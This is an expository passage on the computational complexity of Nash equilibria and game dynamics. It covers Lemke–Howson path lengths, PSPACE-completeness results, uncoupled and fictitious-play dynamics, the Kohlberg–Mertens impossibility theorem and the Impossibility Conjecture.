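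A move changes the cut by a sum of edge weights, some added and some subtracted. If we fix all but one of those weights, the improvement lies between 0 and ε only if the last weight falls in an interval of length ε, which has probability at most φε. Any particular move is therefore unlikely to make a tiny improvement, but the bound has to hold for all 2ⁿ starting cuts at once. Chen, Guo and colleagues show that a long sequence of moves involves so many different combinations of weights that its improvements are very unlikely to all be tiny. The cut then grows noticeably over every long sequence, and since its weight is bounded, the search must stop. This is the n/ε argument again, except that noise rather than a tolerance rules out the tiny gains, so the search ends at an exact local optimum.

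*Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (2023) shows that when local search may move up to three nodes at once, it can take more than polynomially many steps on some graphs, even with noisy weights.

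## Does following the proof step by step lead to the equilibrium?

Both existence proofs describe a walk that must end at an equilibrium. In a two-player game the walk can be a Lemke–Howson path, and in a potential game it is a sequence of improving moves. A computer can follow either walk, but some walks are exponentially long. Only the improving moves resemble what players would do.

### How long the paths are

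The Lemke–Howson method leaves only one free choice, the label to drop at the start. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) constructs games in which every choice leads to an exponentially long path. Each player has d actions, where d is even, and the only equilibrium uses all of them. The number of steps grows in proportion to φ^(3d/2) for the worst label and φ^(3d/4) for the best, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. When d is 100, the payoff tables contain only 20,000 numbers, but φ^(3d/4) is about 5 × 10¹⁵.

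The construction uses polytopes whose corners correspond to strings of 0s and 1s. Each digit stands for a face, and the 1s mark the faces that meet at the corner. A string is allowed if every block of 1s between two 0s has even length, so 0110 can occur but 01110 can't. Each step of the method changes one 1 to 0 and one 0 to 1, so the path is a sequence of strings. Its length follows from a recurrence similar to the one for the Fibonacci numbers.

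The only equilibrium of each of these games uses every action, so it can be found easily by solving one system of linear equations. Savani and von Stengel therefore also constructed games in which one player has more actions than the other. In those games the Lemke–Howson method takes exponentially many steps, and trying supports one after another also takes exponentially many steps on average.

Improving moves can take just as long to reach an equilibrium. Some congestion games have profiles from which every sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long, no matter which player moves at each step.

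### The equilibrium at the end of the path

A long path might still have a shortcut to its end. To show that there is none in general, we can compare finding the end with PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. PSPACE contains NP and every total search problem. Finding the end of a path is in PSPACE, because a computer can follow the path while remembering only its current position.

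Fabrikant and colleagues showed that it is PSPACE-complete to find an equilibrium of a congestion game that improving moves can reach from a given profile. This follows because their chain of reductions preserves the paths of improving moves as well as the local optima. Such reductions are called tight, and they exist for many PLS-complete problems.

No similar notion was available for PPAD, so Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) needed a separate proof. In *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, they showed that finding any of the equilibria that the Lemke–Howson method can reach is PSPACE-complete. They started from Papadimitriou's result, noted earlier, that finding the end of the line that begins at the known start is PSPACE-complete.

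Their proof treats a dropped label as a bonus for one action. The bonus starts so large that the player always uses that action, which leaves a single equilibrium. The proof then follows this equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. In the coordination game, a large bonus for the row player's A gives (A, A), which remains an equilibrium as the bonus shrinks. This agrees with the path for the label rA.

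The bonus may have to rise and fall along the way. The other path for rA connects (B, B) to the mixed equilibrium. Starting from (B, B), both players keep playing B until the bonus reaches 1, where the row player becomes indifferent between A and B. The row player's probability of A rises to 1/3, which makes the column player indifferent. Then the column player's probability of A rises from 0 to 1/3 while the bonus falls back to 0. If the bonus kept rising past 1, the equilibrium at (B, B) would vanish and play would have to jump to (A, A). Goldberg and colleagues construct cases in which the path changes direction exponentially many times.

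The proof also has to show that every label is hard, since a single easy label would make the problem easy. Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of a hard game inside a larger one, so that at least one copy doesn't contain the action with the bonus. The larger game has four extra actions, whose total probability, summed over both players, starts at 1 or more and ends at 1/25 or less. While this total is high, a switch in the copy without the bonus keeps the equilibrium at the start of the line. As the total falls, the switch flips and the equilibrium moves along the line to the other end.

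The problems in the two PSPACE results differ in how many correct answers they can have. Improving moves from a given profile of a congestion game may lead to several equilibria, any of which is acceptable, whereas a Lemke–Howson path has exactly one end once we choose the label. In both cases, as with End-of-Line, it is easier to check a solution than to check that it lies at the end of a given path. Finding some equilibrium of a two-player game could therefore be easy even if finding the one that the Lemke–Howson method returns is not.

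John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a theory of how players choose among equilibria. Players begin with a simplified game, in which each replies to fixed prior beliefs about the others, and this game gradually turns into the real one. Following the equilibrium through this change selects one equilibrium in almost every game. Goldberg and colleagues also proved that computing the selected equilibrium is PSPACE-complete, even with two players, so players who follow the theory face a harder task than finding an equilibrium.

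### Players in potential games

The pairs of strategies along a Lemke–Howson path are usually not equilibria, and no player has a reason to move from one to the next. In contrast, a player makes an improving move because it raises their own payoff, and to find one they need to know only their own payoffs and what the others are currently doing. If players in a finite potential game keep making improving moves, in any order, they reach a pure equilibrium.

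However, the players must move one at a time. In the coordination game, suppose the row player chooses A and the column player chooses B. If both switch to their best replies at once, they reach (B, A), and if they do so again, they return to (A, B).

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed around 1950, avoids this problem by having every player choose, in each round, a best reply to how often the others have played each action so far. Starting from (A, B), both players switch in the second round, as before. But after two rounds each has played A half the time, and A is the better reply whenever the opponent plays it more than a third of the time. So both choose A from the third round on.

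The frequencies of play approach equilibrium in potential games with finitely many actions and, as Julia Robinson proved in 1951, in two-player zero-sum games. In matching pennies, the players keep switching between heads and tails, but the frequencies tend to one half. But Lloyd Shapley found a two-player game with three actions per player in which the frequencies themselves cycle forever under fictitious play.

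### Players who know only their own payoffs

A rule for changing strategies is uncoupled if each player's change may depend on the current profile and their own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Improving moves and Nash's map are both uncoupled. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth deterministic uncoupled dynamic is guaranteed to converge to equilibrium, even in games with only one equilibrium. Convergence here means that small displacements from the equilibrium shrink at an exponential rate.

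Matching pennies shows why. Let p and q be the two players' probabilities of heads, and suppose a smooth rule sets how fast each changes. If the column player earns 2 instead of 1 at (heads, tails), the only equilibrium moves from p = 1/2 to p = 2/5, while q stays at 1/2. The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule gives the row player the same speed at any given profile. That speed must be 0 at both equilibria. Smaller changes to the column player's payoff can put the equilibrium at any p close to 1/2, so when q = 1/2, the row player's speed is 0 at all of these p.

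Near the equilibrium, then, neither player reacts to their own displacement. If u and v are the small displacements of p and q, then to first order u changes at a rate of a × v and v at a rate of b × u, for constants a and b. If a and b have the same sign, some displacements grow. If they have opposite signs, the pair (u, v) goes round an ellipse. If either is 0, some displacements don't change at all. The displacements don't all shrink exponentially in any of these cases. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) gives the general argument. The diagonal entries of the matrix of derivatives at the equilibrium add up to 0, so its eigenvalues can't all have negative real parts.

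Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006) showed that the answer changes if uncoupled players experiment at random. Such players can almost surely reach a pure equilibrium, if there is one, while remembering only the last two rounds. A player repeats their action if everyone did the same thing in both rounds and the action was a best reply, and otherwise picks an action at random. Once the players have played the same pure equilibrium two rounds in a row, they keep playing it. But they are searching the action profiles at random, and in a game with 100 players and two actions each, they may have to go through 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

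### A game with a loop of equilibria

Uncoupled players lack information, so one might hope that rules using everyone's payoffs would do better. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that for some games no rule works, whatever information it uses and however long it takes to compute. The rule must be deterministic and continuous, and it must leave every equilibrium where it is. Their example is a game that Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens had studied in 1986:

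| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **middle** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

The game has six pure equilibria, which form a ring: (top, left), (top, right), (middle, right), (middle, centre), (bottom, centre), (bottom, left), and back to (top, left). Neighbours in the ring differ in one player's action. That player is indifferent between the two actions, and every mixture of them is also an equilibrium. The equilibria therefore form a six-sided loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed profiles. The loop depends on exact ties, so the game is degenerate.

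The theorem uses a strong notion of convergence, which requires a Lyapunov function, meaning a continuous function V that decreases along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, V must therefore be constant on the loop of equilibria.

Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, give a short proof of a general version. For a loop, it amounts to this:

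1. Suppose a suitable dynamic exists. Outside any thin tube around the loop, V falls by at least some fixed amount per unit of time. So after some finite time, the dynamic has carried every mixed profile into the tube.
2. The set of mixed profiles is convex, so we can shrink the loop continuously to a point inside it.
3. Apply the dynamic, for that length of time, to every stage of the shrinking. The loop itself doesn't move, because its points are equilibria, and all the later stages now lie in the tube.
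4. This shrinks the loop to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible because the loop goes once round the tube.

The theorem would be false if convergence meant only that every path ends at some equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues explain this with a disc whose boundary circle plays the role of the loop. Every point inside moves straight up, slowing as it approaches the boundary, and points on the boundary stay still. Every path then ends on the circle, but a point just inside the bottom of the disc travels all the way to the top. V would have to fall along this path, but V is constant on the circle, so its values near the two ends would be almost equal.

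Tiny pushes can make a point cycle under such a dynamic. One push moves a resting point off the bottom of the circle, the dynamic carries it to the top, and a series of pushes along the circle brings it back. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) compares this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors until the system appears to cycle.

Degenerate games have measure zero, but Milionis and colleagues use approximate equilibria to extend the impossibility to a set of games with positive measure. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ε-Nash equilibria of the example still form a ring for ε up to about 0.09, and the hole in the ring survives small changes to the payoffs. However, this version assumes that the dynamic stands still at every ε-Nash equilibrium, even where a player could still gain, so it doesn't cover dynamics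 in which players take any available gain.

Soleymani and colleagues found the same obstacle in games where each player chooses numbers from intervals and the payoffs are quadratic. Some of these games are zero-sum and have a loop of profiles at which no player can gain to first order. The approximate version of the result holds for an open set of such games, and it can still hold when players keep a limited memory of past play. The theorem doesn't cover random or discontinuous rules, or rules that aim for one selected equilibrium.

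### Walking straight to an equilibrium

In a nondegenerate game the equilibria are isolated points, and a rule that meets the strong definition always exists. *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes the simplest one. The rule uses an equilibrium z chosen in advance. From any profile, it moves straight towards z by a small fixed fraction of the distance to the nearest equilibrium, which may not be z. The step length is zero at every equilibrium, so all equilibria are fixed points, and the distance to z is a Lyapunov function.

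This is a strange rule for players to follow. In the coordination game, let z be (A, A), and suppose each player chooses A with probability 0.1. Both would gain by moving to B, but the rule moves them towards A until they stop at the mixed equilibrium, which is the worst of the three equilibria for both players.

The rule is also hard to compute, because it depends on z. Suppose a fast program could compute the step at any profile in any game. One run would give a direction, and the line in that direction passes through z. Finding the equilibria on a given line is easy, and for two players it requires only quadratic inequalities in one variable. In the coordination game, take the line on which both players choose A with the same probability λ. Neither player can gain if

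- 2λ ≤ 3λ² − 2λ + 1, so that A earns no more than the current payoff, and
- 1 − λ ≤ 3λ² − 2λ + 1, so that B earns no more than it either.

In the range from 0 to 1, only λ = 0, 1/3 and 1 satisfy both, and they give the game's three equilibria. A fast program for the rule would therefore find an equilibrium of any two-player game, so P would equal PPAD.

The rule remains hard to compute even if it sends different starting points to different equilibria. Biggar and colleagues also construct a dynamic that divides the space into parallel slabs, steers the points in each slab towards a different equilibrium, and blends the directions near the borders. The direction from a random point leads exactly to the equilibrium if the game has only one, but if there are several, the blending makes it miss all of them with probability 1. A fast program for this dynamic could therefore be used to decide whether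 a game has a unique equilibrium, which is NP-hard, so every problem in NP would have a fast randomized algorithm.

### A dynamic with a computable Lyapunov function

These two results concern particular constructions. Biggar and colleagues prove more generally that PPAD = CLS if there are two fast programs, f and L, that work for every game and meet the following conditions. Given a profile x written with a limited number of digits, f returns the next profile, written with no more digits, and L returns a whole number with polynomially many digits. If x is an equilibrium, then f(x) = x. Otherwise, L(f(x)) is larger than L(x). L is a Lyapunov function with the sign reversed, because it rises instead of falling.

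L is a whole number with a limited number of digits, so every path of the dynamic must stop, though it may do so only after exponentially many steps. The theorem therefore also covers dynamics that are too slow to be useful.

The proof reduces finding an equilibrium of a two-player game G to ITER, the problem that defines PLS. In ITER, we are given a program C for which C(y) is never smaller than y, and we must find a y such that C(y) > y and C(C(y)) = C(y).

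1. Write each number y as a pair (m, x), where the leading digits give m and the remaining digits encode a profile x.
2. If x is a valid profile and m = L(x), let C(m, x) = (L(f(x)), f(x)). This is the next profile together with its value.
3. Otherwise, let C(y) = y.
4. As an exception, send the number 0 to (L(x₀), x₀), where x₀ is any profile. This provides the start.

C never returns a smaller number. If x is not an equilibrium, L rises, and because L occupies the leading digits, the number rises too. If x is an equilibrium, the pair stays the same.

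Let y be a solution and let C(y) = (L(z), z). Since C maps this pair to itself, (L(f(z)), f(z)) = (L(z), z), so f(z) = z. But if z were not an equilibrium, L(f(z)) would be larger than L(z). So z is an equilibrium of G, and we can read it off from C(y).

For example, suppose the dynamic goes from x₀ to x₁ to an equilibrium x₂, with values 3, 5 and 6. Then C maps 0 to (3, x₀), (3, x₀) to (5, x₁), (5, x₁) to (6, x₂), and (6, x₂) to itself. The solution on this path is (5, x₁). C maps a mismatched pair such as (4, x₁) to itself, so it isn't a solution, and C maps no other pair to it.

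Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so the reduction puts all of PPAD inside PLS. PPAD would then equal PPAD ∩ PLS, which is CLS. Earlier, we couldn't reduce End-of-Line to ITER because we had no fast way to give each node a number that rises along every arrow, and L would supply such a number for every game. The reduction doesn't use the continuity of f, so the theorem also applies to discontinuous rules.

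The theorem is compatible with the one about the Kohlberg–Mertens game, which shows that no continuous dynamics for that game has the required Lyapunov function. That game is degenerate, and the classes would collapse even if f and L worked only for nondegenerate games, because solving those is enough to find approximate equilibria of all games.

### The Impossibility Conjecture

A dynamic that converges in the strong sense has a Lyapunov function by definition, but that function may be hard to compute even if the dynamic's next step is easy to compute. The theorem doesn't rule out such a dynamic.

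Biggar and colleagues conjecture that this is impossible too. Their Impossibility Conjecture is that if a dynamic converges to equilibrium in every game and its next step is always easy to compute, then P = PPAD. The conjecture doesn't follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, because such a dynamic could take exponentially many steps to converge. Milionis and colleagues point out that some systems with an easily computed next step converge to points that are PSPACE-complete to find.

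Biggar and colleagues explain why the conjecture is hard to prove by defining a game between Bob, who tries to prove it, and Alice, who claims to have a convergent dynamic. Bob, who has polynomial time, names profiles of a two-player game, and Alice tells him where her dynamic sends each one. Bob wins if he finds an approximate equilibrium. Alice wins if he fails and she can then exhibit a convergent dynamic that agrees with all her answers.

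If P ≠ PPAD, Alice has a winning strategy. She moves each of Bob's profiles by an exponentially small amount in a standard direction that shifts each player's probability towards actions that earn more than their current payoff. Bob could have computed these answers himself, so he learns nothing new from them, and in some games he fails. Afterwards, Alice surrounds each of his profiles with a tiny ball. Her dynamic jumps straight to one equilibrium, T, outside the balls and blends that jump with her earlier answers inside them.

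She must still show that no path cycles among the balls forever. Biggar and colleagues prove that a cycle would require T to lie extremely close to a line through two points that Bob already knows. Bob could then have found an approximate equilibrium by solving the quadratic inequalities for that line, but he found none, so no path cycles. A proof that relies only on queries to the dynamic therefore can't establish the conjecture, and the proofs for the three special cases above all rely only on queries. A successful proof would have to use the fact that a short program computes the dynamic, which need not be true of Alice's final dynamic.

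### Will the players get there?

Economists often respond to the hardness results by saying that players adjust to one another rather than solve for an equilibrium, and that they eventually reach one. In potential games this is correct, though reaching an exact equilibrium may take exponentially many moves. With an exact potential, players can reach an approximate equilibrium much sooner.

For general games, the computational objection is that a computer could simulate any process that reliably and quickly led players to equilibrium, so randomized algorithms could solve every problem in PPAD quickly. This argument doesn't rule out slow processes, but theorems on dynamics show that certain kinds of rule cannot work in every game, however long the players continue.

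Defenders of the equilibrium concept can reply that a prediction doesn't have to work in every game. The hard instances encode circuits, and the Kohlberg–Mertens game depends on exact ties. The games people actually play may have more structure. But there is evidence that such failures aren't confined to contrived examples. Milionis and colleagues cite simulations in which many learning rules become chaotic in wide classes of games, and a study in which cycles of best replies predicted when six learning rules would fail to converge. They report that experiments with human subjects support this finding.

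Players can more easily reach a weaker kind of equilibrium. If each player uses a no-regret rule, which does nearly as well over time as the best fixed action would have done, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over action profiles under which no player would gain on average by committing to one fixed action while the others keep following the distribution. Day-to-day play can still cycle or behave chaotically, though.

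Some researchers would therefore change what counts as the outcome of a game. *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* proposes the sets of profiles to which natural dynamics converge, including cycles. Biggar and colleagues define the meaning of a game as the rule that turns any distribution of starting points into a distribution over the sets where the replicator dynamic ends up. In this dynamic, an action's probability grows in proportion to how much more it earns than the player's average.

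They conjecture that one fast algorithm can list these sets for any game, and that another can determine which set a given starting point leads to. Both conjectures are open, and the second seems ambitious. Soleymani and colleagues cite a proof that no-regret learning in games can simulate any computation, so in some games, predicting where learners will go may be as hard as predicting what an arbitrary program will do.
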